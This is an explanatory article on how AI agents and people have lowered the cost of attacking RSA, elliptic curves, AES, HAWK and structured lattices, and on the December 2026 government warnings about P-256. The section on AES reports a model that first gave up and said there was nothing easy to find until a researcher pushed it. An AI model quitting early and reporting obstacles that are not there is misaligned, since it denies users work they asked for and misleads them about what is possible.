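- for 2,048 bits: e^(81.01 − 55.78) = e^25.23, or about 9 × 10^10.

At Lu's efficiency and prices, factoring a 1,024-bit key would take about 390,000 GPU-days, or a little over six months on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, and cost $33 million. Factoring a 2,048-bit key would take a million GPUs 1.2 million years and cost about $4 × 10^16, hundreds of times the annual output of the world economy.

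These figures are very rough. The same team factored RSA-240 and RSA-250 with the same software, so the two can be used to test the formula. It predicts that RSA-250 is 2.7 times as hard to factor as RSA-240, but the real ratio was 3.1, counting only sieving and linear algebra. If the formula underestimated the increase by the same proportion over every further 34 bits, a 1,024-bit number would be 140 times as hard as RSA-260 rather than 80, and a 2,048-bit number 7 × 10^12 times as hard rather than 9 × 10^10.

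Other estimates fall in a similar range. The Russian magazine Хакер, in *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), puts a 1,024-bit key at 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years. That is 185 to 370 times the work for RSA-250, where the formula gives about 200. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, rates an 862-bit key, the size of RSA-260, at 74 bits of security, or about 2^74 operations. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives 2^80 operations for 1,024 bits and 2^112 for 2,048, which are 64 and 3 × 10^11 times the work for RSA-260. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because such estimates usually start from the same formula.

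For 1,024 bits, a factor between 60 and 150 seems reasonable. For 2,048 bits, the uncertainty spans at least two orders of magnitude, but the error would have to be far larger than that for RSA-2048 to be feasible to factor.

The linear algebra adds a practical difficulty at 1,024 bits. In theory, the number of matrix rows grows roughly with the square root of the total work, so the matrix would have about six billion rows, roughly nine times as many as Lu's. Many GPUs would have to share the matrix and stay closely connected for weeks or months, so spare capacity scattered around a data centre would not be suitable.

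Forecasts of when an RSA modulus of a given size will be factored have a poor record. *Factorization of a 768-Bit RSA Modulus* noted that a 512-bit modulus had been factored in 1999, and said it was reasonable to expect a similar academic effort to factor a 1,024-bit one well within the next decade. The forecast had some basis, since by the formula the step from 768 to 1,024 bits is smaller than the step from 512 to 768. Yet nearly 17 years later, nobody has publicly factored the 1,024-bit challenge number.

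People have factored longer numbers, but only ones with a special form. In September 2026 someone factored the 1,277-bit number 2^1277 − 1 with a variant of the sieve that exploits the number's simple formula. "Factorization of a 768-bit RSA Modulus" describes an earlier case, 2^1039 − 1, which was about ten times easier to factor than RSA-768 despite being 271 bits longer. RSA keys are made from random primes and have no such form, so these results do not apply to them.

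### Elliptic curves

The classical records on elliptic curves have moved much more slowly.

| Year | Problem | Size | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Curve over a prime field | 109 bits | Computers of about 10,300 volunteers | 549 days |
| 2009 | Curve over a prime field | 112 bits | More than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles | About 6 months |
| 2016 | Curve over a binary field | 117 bits | 64 to 576 FPGAs | About 6 months |
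| 2017 | Curve with extra symmetry | 114 bits | 2,000 processor cores | About 6 months |
| 2020 | secp256k1, key in a known interval | 114 bits | 256 GPUs | 13 days |

In the last row, the key lay in a known range of 2^114 values. The solvers used the kangaroo method, a relative of Pollard's rho that needs about 2√w steps for a range of w values. That comes to about 2^58 steps, or about a billion steps per second on each GPU.

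None of the records in this table involved AI agents. The interval record had reached 129 bits by 2025. No AI-assisted result on curves compares with RSA-260 or RSA-896.

AI agents could well help someone set an elliptic-curve record, much as they did for RSA. An obvious target would be Certicom's challenges, whose next size, 131 bits, was still entirely unsolved in October 2026. A 131-bit curve over a prime field would take about 4.6 × 10^19 steps, roughly as many as the 129-bit interval record needed, so the computation is within reach. At the GPU speed of 2020 it would take about 530,000 GPU-days. If newer chips and better code together made each GPU ten times faster, 2,048 of them could finish in 26 days.

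The record would still provide very little information about 256-bit curves. A million GPUs, each performing a billion steps per second, would take about 10^16 years to complete the 3 × 10^38 steps for secp256k1. A tenfold speed-up would reduce this to about 10^15 years.

Cryptographers measure security in bits, where b bits mean that an attack takes about 2^b steps. Ten is about 2^3.3, so a tenfold speed-up removes about 3.3 bits and leaves a 128-bit curve with about 124.7. An attacker would need 14 or 15 successive tenfold improvements to remove 48 bits and bring the curve down to the level of a 1,024-bit RSA key.

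A speed-up also increases the breakable key length less for elliptic curves than for RSA. Pollard's rho takes about √n steps for n possible keys, so running it ten times faster lets an attacker break a key only 6.6 bits longer. Near the present RSA record, the same speed-up to the number field sieve lets an attacker break a key about 80 bits longer.

There is also less for an agent to tune. Each step of Pollard's rho adds two points, which takes about six multiplications modulo a large prime when many walks share a division. Programmers have worked on this loop for more than 20 years. An agent might find faster multiplication code for a new chip, but Pollard's rho has no polynomials to choose and no final matrix whose size depends on earlier settings.

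### Keys at risk

Owners of old, short RSA keys are most at risk. In 2009 someone factored the 512-bit key that Texas Instruments used to sign software for its calculators. In 2015 factoring RSA-129, a 426-bit number, took about a day and $30 of cloud computing. TLDR Dev (2026) links to Matthew McPherrin's account of factoring the RSA keys of a 1990s certificate authority, an organisation that vouched for the identity of websites. Such a key can still be dangerous if a forgotten device or program trusts it.

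RSA keys of 1,024 bits are no longer safe against a rich attacker. A government or a company with a large GPU cluster could pay the $33 million needed to factor one key. At that price, factoring makes sense only for a valuable target, such as a key that signs updates for equipment still in use. If the attack became ten times cheaper, it would cost about $3 million, and more attackers could afford it.

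*Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that agents at Google DeepMind found a way to share computation when factoring several 1,024-bit keys, so that each additional key takes about 30 times less work. An attacker who only wants to forge signatures can do so without factoring if they can get the key's owner to process enough chosen numbers without the usual padding.

People who recorded encrypted messages in the past can also benefit. Replacing a 1,024-bit key today does not protect a message encrypted directly with it in 2005, because anyone who kept a copy can decrypt it once factoring the key becomes affordable.

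Weis says his result does not affect RSA-2048, and the cost calculations for 2,048 bits support him.

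## New methods of attack found with and without AI

The agents that helped to factor RSA-260 and RSA-896 reduced the computation needed to run a known method. A new method can also change how fast the required computation grows as keys get longer. In the second half of 2026, people and AI systems both published new methods, some for attacking RSA and others for attacking ciphers and post-quantum schemes. Those outside RSA are the best public evidence of what AI can discover when nobody gives it the method.

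### Forging RSA signatures without factoring

In September 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria forged signatures for a 1,024-bit RSA key without factoring it or learning the private key. According to Хакер, they wrote all the code without AI and used no GPUs.

The attack works on raw RSA, which applies the private key directly to a number, without the padding that signature standards add. The raw signature of a number m is m^d modulo N, where d is the private exponent, so the signature of a product is the product of the signatures modulo N. With the toy modulus N = 77 and d = 43, the signature of 2 is 30 and the signature of 3 is 38. Anyone who has these two signatures can sign 6 without knowing d, because 30 × 38 leaves remainder 62 modulo 77. The forged signature passes verification with the public exponent, 7, because 62^7 leaves remainder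 6 modulo 77.

To forge signatures on arbitrary messages, an attacker first needs signatures on a large set of numbers from which the others can be built. The attacker gets these from an oracle, a device or service that applies the private key to any number it receives, and chooses which numbers to submit with a variant of the number field sieve. In the ordinary sieve, a pair of numbers is useful only if both factor into small primes. In this variant, the oracle can sign one of the two directly, so only the other has to factor, which happens far more often. Once the attacker has the full set of signatures, they no longer need the oracle.

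*Des chercheurs publient une nouvelle méthode pour casser les signatures RSA* reports that the experiment took 2^32 queries (about 4.3 billion) and 1,380 core-years of computing over five months. Each further signature takes 180 core-years. The oracle was a commercial hardware security module, a device that protects private keys.

Tom's Hardware lists the estimated number of operations for longer keys as well.

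| Key length | Factoring | Forging | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2^80 | 2^65 | 33,000 |
| 2,048 bits | 2^112 | 2^90 | 4 million |
| 3,072 bits | 2^128 | 2^105 | 8 million |
| 4,096 bits | 2^144 | 2^119 | 34 million |

The ratio rises with the key length, so the saving is more than a constant factor. The new method replaces the constant 1.923 in the sieve's running-time formula with about 1.526, the value for numbers of a special form, which makes the exponent 21% smaller at every key length. Reducing the 112 bits for factoring a 2,048-bit key by this proportion gives about 89 bits, close to the 90 in the table.

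Measured in core-years, the saving at 1,024 bits is smaller than the table implies. Factoring a key of that size would take 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years, which is 360 to 720 times as much computing as the forgery, rather than 33,000 times. The core-year comparison is probably more reliable because the figure for the forgery comes from a computation that someone ran.

The common padded signature formats, PKCS#1 v1.5 and RSA-PSS, do not give an attacker a raw oracle, and the researchers consider the attack impractical against them. It does threaten some hardware security modules and some services that issue blind signatures, where the signer does not see what it signs. One such service is Privacy Pass, which Apple and Cloudflare use to let people prove they have passed a check without identifying themselves. An attacker would have to request about 2^43 (nine trillion) tokens, which Heninger,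 one of the researchers, compares to a day of Cloudflare's traffic. Most operators also change their keys regularly, so an old security module that nobody monitors seems a more realistic target.

The cryptographer Karsten Nohl told reporters that the work would be a conceptual breakthrough if it survived review. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, objects that only the implementation is new, because the idea dates from 2007. Both descriptions are fair, because Joux, Naccache and Thomé published the theory in 2007, but most people could still assume that forging an RSA signature was as hard as factoring the key until someone ran the attack at 1,024 bits.

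Heninger said that AI and GPUs would "almost certainly" reduce the cost further. The AI part took about six weeks. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* reports that Google DeepMind's agents, in joint work with the same two institutions, tuned the attack and repeated the 1,024-bit forgery with 3.5 times less processor time. The agents also extended the attack to signatures with fixed padding, which makes more systems vulnerable. If the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more, such padding adds no protection, and the agents' method is 1,600 times better than the best earlier attack at 1,024 bits. Standard signatures are still not vulnerable because they hash the message first, which leaves the attacker little control over the block.

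Nobody has reported a GPU version of the improved attack. If each GPU replaced about 600 processor cores, as in the factoring of RSA-260, the attack would take about 240 GPU-days and cost about $20,000, compared with $33 million for factoring a 1,024-bit key. This is an optimistic guess, since the two programs differ. But if the price were close to that, getting access to an oracle would be much harder than paying for the computation.

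The operation counts imply 2^25 times as much work for a 2,048-bit key, or 46 billion core-years with the original code. With the same optimistic savings, a million GPUs would need about 22 years. That is infeasible, but far shorter than the 1.2 million years for factoring.

### Google's factoring result

On 25 November 2026 Google Research published a new factoring algorithm found by AI. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that the company's researchers built the system, called Cogentic, and gave it one initial instruction. Cogentic, which runs on the Gemini 4 model, uses some agents to pursue different lines of proof and others to look for errors in them, and it records each intermediate result that survives. It produced the proof and a version for the proof checker Lean without further human input.

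The result improves what mathematicians can guarantee about factoring, not how fast anyone can factor. The usual notation for such running times, as *Integer Factoring Algorithms* defines it, is

L[α, c] = exp(c (ln N)^α (ln ln N)^(1−α)).

A smaller α means slower growth. The number field sieve has α = 1/3 and c = 1.923, but its analysis relies on unproved assumptions about how often numbers factor into small primes. The best fully proved bound was L[1/2, 1], which Lenstra and Pomerance published in 1992, until Cogentic proved L[1/3, 105].

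The constant 105 makes an enormous difference, as the formulas show for a 2,048-bit number when one ignores their smaller terms.

| Method | Running time | Steps at 2,048 bits | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | √N | 10^308 | Yes |
| Lenstra and Pomerance, 1992 | L[1/2, 1] | 10^44 | Yes |
| Number field sieve | L[1/3, 1.923] | 10^35 | No |
| Cogentic, 2026 | L[1/3, 105] | 10^1921 | Yes |

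At this size, the new guarantee is far weaker than the guarantee for trying every possible divisor. It improves on the 1992 bound only for numbers of about 60 trillion bits, each of which would take several terabytes to store. The algorithm may well run faster than guaranteed, but Google has not shown that it beats the number field sieve at any size. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* also notes that the result is subexponential and does not break RSA.

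In an open experiment, coding agents looked for a method that scales better than the sieve and produced only a list of obstacles. Their failure is weak evidence that no such method exists, because agents sometimes give up too early.

### HAWK and seven-round AES

An AI agent gave up in this way in one of two projects that Anthropic described in July 2026. The company had asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best attack against a weakened version of AES, the standard block cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) recounts that the model at first found nothing and reported that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher told it that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so do not try. The model then rewrote its own working instructions to require new ideas.

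AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the attack targets a version with seven. The best earlier attacks compute a large table in advance and then look for matches. At one stage, the attacker has to try 256 values and look up each one. Mythos found a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with further optimisations the attack became 200 to 800 times faster. The main idea took three days and three short prompts, none of which contained mathematics.

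Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) calls this attack a modest constant-factor improvement on work from 2013. The attack still takes about 2^89 operations, and the attacker first needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. That is about 65,000 times the number of operations, so even a much faster computation would not make the attack practical.

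The second project had more serious consequences. HAWK was a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard and had survived two years of expert review. Its public key describes a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, in a form that hides the lattice's simple shape. Recovering that shape reveals the private key. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if they could find it efficiently, and Mythos found such a symmetry.

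| Version of HAWK | Cost of best attack before | Cost after | Fall in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small test version | 2^64 | 2^38 | 41% |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 28% |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 37% |

The figures for the two larger versions are from PostQuantum. Anthropic says the attack halves the effective key size, meaning that HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security. The exponent falls by less than half in these figures, but HAWK-512 still drops well below 128 bits, the usual minimum. Longer keys would restore the security but reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

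Each of the two results cost about $100,000 in model usage. Finding, developing and checking the HAWK attack took 60 hours. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, and mostly advised the agents on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. One agent rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work.

Green points out that the HAWK attack combines tools that specialists already knew and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. The attack is still a discovery rather than tuning, because nobody had seen that the tools applied. Human researchers went much further against SIKE, another post-quantum candidate, when they broke it completely, at full size, in about an hour on a laptop in 2022.

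The AES attack took people much longer to check than the HAWK attack. HAWK's designers had supplied a weakened challenge key, and anyone can run the new attack's code to recover it in a few hours. Nobody can run the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers, neither a specialist in cryptography, spent nearly a month gaining confidence in it. A claimed method for factoring RSA keys faster would be easy to check if it worked at sizes people can test, but would need a proof if it applied only to very long keys.

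Mythos has also attacked LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needs 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. The model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos's gains against the hash function SHA-1 and the cipher Salsa20 were less than tenfold. The gain seems to depend heavily on how thoroughly people have already studied the target.

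RSA is among the most studied targets, which should make large discoveries less likely. But Green thinks too few people have worked on the problems behind public-key cryptography, including RSA, to be certain that no better attack exists. He is more confident about ciphers such as AES, whose messy design leaves little structure to exploit.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four more papers, with results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main result is a quantum algorithm against the kind of lattice problem that protects ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves. These standards use structured lattices, in which a short list of numbers determines the whole grid. This structure makes keys small but might also help an attacker, although the best practical attacks don't use it.

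The new algorithm exploits the pattern and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The advantage appears only for extremely large structures. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards use structures of degree 256, 512 or 1,024, far below that range. Researchers who reviewed the paper told NPR that the attack would need at least 2^1000 qubits (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). That is about 10^301 qubits, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

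A new attack can take more steps than an old one at every size in use, even if its step count grows more slowly. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps for size n and the new one takes 2^(c(log₂ n)²), where c is a constant.

| Size n | Old attack | New attack, c = 5 | New attack, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^320 | 2^128 |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^500 | 2^200 |
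| 4,096 | 2^1024 | 2^720 | 2^288 |

With c = 5, the new attack is slower than the old one at 1,024 bits but faster at 4,096 bits. Making the program a thousand times faster would only reduce the work at 1,024 bits from 2^500 steps to the equivalent of about 2^490. Lowering c to 2 would make the new attack faster than the old one at 1,024 bits, but c is part of the exponent, and reducing it usually takes new mathematics.

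*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) says that constants "can be and very often are improved", and that one can no longer assume quantum computers are unable to solve these structured problems. Years earlier, Aaronson had asked why the standards did not simply use unstructured lattices and accept larger keys. Anthropic says it tried and failed to extend the algorithm into a practical threat. The company still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key systems available, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. These positions are compatible because Aaronson is concerned with later improvements, which the discoverer's failed attempt in the first weeks does little to rule out.

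More than 20 cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group over the preceding weekend. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, quotes their assessment at length. They found that the attack falls far short of compromising the standards, and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. Delay would leave people relying on RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. The group also made these recommendations:

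- Organisations should use the highest security level their application can support.
- They should consider hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems in which a broken scheme is easy to replace.
- Standards bodies should approve more schemes of different designs, even if these are less efficient.

The group was somewhat reassured that Anthropic reported no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The value of a failed search as evidence depends on how thorough it was, so the group asked AI companies to publish what they attempted and how much effort they put into each system.

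Researchers have also tried to attack lattices with quantum algorithms. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose 1990s algorithm helped inspire Shor's, posted a draft claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem closely linked to lattices. PostQuantum (2026) reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then published a theorem that rules out his approach, and that they knew of no meaningful way around it. Simon revised his paper in October, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn the theorem.

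### Where tuning follows discovery

| Result | Found by | Effect on cost | Systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-260 sieving | Engineer with AI agents | Constant: about 10 times cheaper | Short RSA keys |
| Raw-RSA forgery | People | Growth: exponent about a fifth smaller | Raw-RSA oracles with 1,024-bit keys |
| Faster forgery code | AI agents, in work with people | Constant: 3.5 times cheaper | The same oracles |
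| Factoring guarantee | AI | Growth, but only of the proved bound | None |
| HAWK | AI with one researcher | Growth: exponent 28% to 41% smaller | None |
| Seven-round AES | AI | Constant: 200 to 800 times faster | None |
| Structured lattices | AI | Growth: quasi-polynomial, at huge sizes | None |

AI systems have already found methods that change how the amount of computation an attack needs grows, but people found the new method with the most practical effect on RSA. It matters because it already runs on 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use, so every reduction in computation makes an attack affordable to more people.

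Tuning is worth an attacker's effort when a method works at or near a useful size. The forgery code is an obvious candidate because its sieving jobs could probably run on GPUs, much as Lu's did. Optimising Google's factoring algorithm or the lattice algorithm would achieve nothing until someone reduced the constants in their exponents.

Optimisation may also follow the discovery of a new method faster than before. It took 19 years for the forgery idea to be implemented at full scale, and agents then improved that implementation within six weeks. The agents had working code and the original researchers to draw on, so the two periods are not directly comparable. Still, a new factoring method that worked at practical sizes would probably be optimised quickly.

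None of the results in the table gives a faster attack on elliptic curves.

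## The undisclosed discoveries behind the December 2026 warnings

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. By 5 December, neither the agencies nor the companies had published the discoveries or named the affected systems. Many cryptographers suspect a faster attack on 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256. Such an attack would matter more in practice than anything AI has publicly achieved against RSA or elliptic curves.

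### The official statements

The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In a joint statement they said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They made this assessment together with the companies involved. As The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out, they named no affected system and set no timetable. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's term for the most advanced AI.)

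The NSA sounded more urgent in a separate press release, telling the owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat". Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

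Some early coverage confused these discoveries with the quantum algorithm for structured lattices that Anthropic had published two days before. thezvi reports that the warnings came from separate, unpublished results at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The NSA's advice fits this account, because it still recommends that everyone use ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards that Anthropic's lattice algorithm concerns. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reviewed Anthropic's published results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in both standards. It also plans to retire RSA and elliptic curves sooner than it had intended, but Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST has given no new dates.

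Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a short joint statement supporting the government's guidance. Biometric Update lists Meta as a ninth signatory. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the warning reinforced the need for organisations with sensitive data to migrate faster, while keeping a measured approach. None of them said what the discoveries were.

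### What the NSA wants replaced

The most informative document is a technical advisory that the NSA published with its press release. The agency keeps two lists of approved algorithms, CNSA 1.0 from 2015 and the post-quantum CNSA 2.0. It now wants operators to search their systems for algorithms on neither list. The table summarises the passages that Valsorda (2026) quotes and explains in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*.

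| Algorithms | The NSA's advice |
|---|---|
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Move to these now |
| Hybrids of ML-KEM with an elliptic curve | Acceptable where a system needs a hybrid |
| RSA with 3,072 bits, P-384 | Use when updating infrastructure that cannot move yet |
| RSA with 2,048 bits | Use only where older systems require it |
| Curves other than P-384 and P-521, EdDSA signatures, pairing-based cryptography, DSA | Find every use |

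The last row includes Bitcoin's secp256k1, P-256, and Ed25519, a signature scheme built on Curve25519, the other 256-bit curve widely used on the internet.

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA does not call any of these algorithms broken or weakened, and approves none of them for national security systems anyway. The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that cannot be fixed immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

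### Changes to browsers and websites

A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has signed the site's certificate. Often a chain of authorities is involved, with a root authority vouching for an intermediate one that signs for the site. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authority keys that use P-256 from 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site with such a key in its chain will see a full-page warning. The rule does not cover the site's own key, though Google strongly encourages owners to move that away from P-256 too.

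The change affects a large part of the web at short notice. Infobae's *Google Chrome dejará de confiar en estos sitios web* (2026) cites a count of 629 million new certificates in November 2026, 27.5% of them signed by authorities with P-256 keys. The count covers certificates, not websites, and leaves out chains where P-256 appears only higher up. Owners of the affected certificates have about 15 weeks to replace them. Google's own certificate authority has asked its customers to switch to a chain that uses RSA.

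Starting with the certificate authorities makes sense if an attack is possible but expensive. An authority's key lets an attacker issue certificates for almost any site, while a website's key only lets them impersonate that website. An attacker who could afford to recover only a few keys would therefore gain far more from an authority's key.

Mozilla is changing how Firefox agrees on encryption keys. Firefox will still prefer a hybrid of ML-KEM and Curve25519, which already protects 52% of its connections. If a server does not support the hybrid, Firefox will favour P-384 over Curve25519 and P-256. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* also says the company will work with the few certificate authorities that still use weaker keys before it announces a plan for them. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, moved its target for completing the post-quantum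 transition from 2029 to 2027.

### What people infer from the warning

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded within hours that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He gives several reasons:

- The NSA attributes the threat to discoveries by AI companies and mentions no advance in quantum hardware. A new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a machine to run it, so he thinks the attack must be classical.
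- The advisory excludes the 256-bit curves but accepts P-384 and RSA for the time being.
- Pairing-based cryptography, which the NSA also wants operators to look for, mostly relies on groups of about the same size.
- The NSA had always advised against hybrids and now allows them, which suggests it is in a great hurry.

He reads "immediate and widespread" as a hint that the attack is barely practical, so that few organisations could pay for it at present.

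Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the consultancy Symbolic Software, is more cautious. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) summarises his argument that P-256's absence from the new advisory is weak evidence of a new break, because the NSA dropped the curve from its approved list a decade ago. UNN's *Google and Mozilla are abandoning the cryptographic standard following an NSA warning* reports that he also told reporters there was no reason to think the internet was about to collapse.

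Kobeissi is right about the list, since an official who copied out the 2015 rules would have produced the same exclusions without knowing of any attack. Google's decision is harder to explain this way because the NSA's rules do not bind it. A quantum computer that could break P-256 would soon threaten P-384 too, because Shor's algorithm needs only about 1.5 times as many logical qubits and 3.4 times as many gates for the longer key. It would also threaten RSA. Moving millions of certificates from P-256 to RSA or P-384 in 15 weeks therefore does little against quantum computers, but would help a lot against a classical attack that works on 256-bit curves. Google has not given this reason and describes the change as part of its preparations for post-quantum cryptography.

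Mozilla says nobody has disclosed the discoveries to it, but it understands that there has been "a substantial advance in classical cryptanalysis" of at least one widely used public-key system. For planning purposes, its engineers assume that well-resourced states may now be able to break such a system. They call this an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. Mozilla does not claim to know that anyone has recovered a key.

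The most direct claim comes from an anonymous source whom Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, calls reliable. The source told him that P-256 was broken and that other things were safe for now, but he does not know the details. He notes that cryptographers call a system broken once it is weaker than it should be, even if nobody could exploit the weakness. Security specialists who spoke to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, which is consistent with a break that nobody could exploit.

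Schneier and Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, both drew on Valsorda's analysis of the same paragraph of the advisory, so their agreement adds little evidence. Google's action and Schneier's source are stronger evidence because they may reflect private knowledge.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA dropped P-256 from its list of approved algorithms in 2015 because it had a secret attack, and that AI has now rediscovered it. But the 2015 list also dropped AES with 128-bit keys, and hardly anyone takes that as a sign that the NSA could break AES. The NSA may have dropped both because it wanted larger safety margins, although it still accepted 3,072-bit RSA, which is about as strong as P-256 was thought to be.

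### The rumours about RSA-2048

Rumours that AI companies had broken encryption were spreading a week before the official warnings. thezvi traces much of the early talk to Scott Aaronson, who wrote on 25 November that he was virtually certain the companies were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". He expected some of the new algorithms to break systems in use. He did not say that anyone had factored a 2048-bit key, but people imagined it because RSA-2048 is the best-known target.

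On 30 November The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. int08h quotes the list, which includes factoring, the problem RSA relies on, as well as discrete logarithms and lattices. The list is too broad to show which of these problems, if any, had become easier to solve.

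Asked which systems people should worry about, Cloudflare chief executive Matthew Prince said they should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes a post in which he wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and added that he could not give all the details yet. His answer about RSA could describe what he had learned, or it could simply be the standard advice, since quantum computers threaten both systems and everyone has to replace both.

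The second explanation seems much more likely. The NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap and tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in older systems, and Google is moving its own customers to RSA. These choices would not make sense if either organisation knew of a practical way to factor such keys. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) notes that the preference for 3,072 bits is not new. Bellovin, who writes that blog, infers that AI has made no progress on factoring. That goes slightly too far, because RSA-3072 would still be acceptable after a modest improvement in factoring. But there is no public evidence that anyone has broken RSA-2048.

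### Whether tuning could explain a weaker P-256

If 256-bit curves are much weaker than people thought, tuning of known methods almost certainly isn't the reason. A tenfold speed-up of Pollard's rho removes only 3.3 of a curve's 128 bits of security. The table shows the effect of larger reductions. It assumes that a GPU can run about a billion steps of the unknown attack per second, as it could with Pollard's rho in 2020, and uses the price of $3.50 per GPU-hour from the factoring of RSA-260. The last column reduces the exponent for P-384 by the same proportion.

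| Steps to break P-256 | Cost of one P-256 key | Steps to break P-384 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^128, as previously believed | $3 × 10^26 | 2^192 |
| 2^100 | $10^18 | 2^150 |
| 2^70 | $1.1 billion | 2^105 |
| 2^64 | $18 million | 2^96 |

Cryptographers would call P-256 broken if an attack took 2^100 steps, although nobody would have the resources to carry it out. Even that would require eight or nine successive tenfold improvements. Mozilla's assumption about well-resourced states corresponds to an attack closer to 2^70 steps, which would require 17 or 18. Better code or settings cannot produce gains that large for a method programmers have already optimised so thoroughly.

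The table also shows why P-384 could be a reasonable stopgap. If a government had barely enough resources to attack P-256, the same attack on P-384 would still be infeasible, as long as the work required grows nearly exponentially with key length.

A real weakening would therefore point to new mathematics, though this is an inference from the limits of the known method and no official has confirmed it. Elliptic curves have resisted attack for so long because the idea behind the number field sieve has no general equivalent for them. *Index calculus*, the family of methods that applies this idea to discrete logarithms in finite fields, breaks numbers into small primes and combines the results. Points on a curve do not break up in a comparable way, and *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) reported in October that there was still no known index calculus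 method for elliptic curves in general.

int08h asks what an attacker would need besides the public key. If the attack requires many signatures from one device, the discrete logarithm problem may be as hard as ever, and the weakness may lie in how some devices sign. But replacing P-256 with P-384 would probably not fix such a flaw, so Google's rule would be an odd response to it. An attack might also rely on an enormous table that someone computes once for P-256 and reuses for every key. Breaking the first key would then take a huge amount of computation, and breaking each later key would take much less.

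Once such a method existed, tuning would matter again, because a tenfold speed-up would cut the cost of breaking a key from $1.1 billion to about $110 million.

### The published discrete-logarithm papers

New mathematics on this problem did appear in the autumn of 2026. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a version in Lean. The hypothesis held that a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum then used the result to solve discrete logarithms on elliptic curves in subexponential time. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* gives the expected number of steps for a curve over a b-bit prime field as

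2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)).

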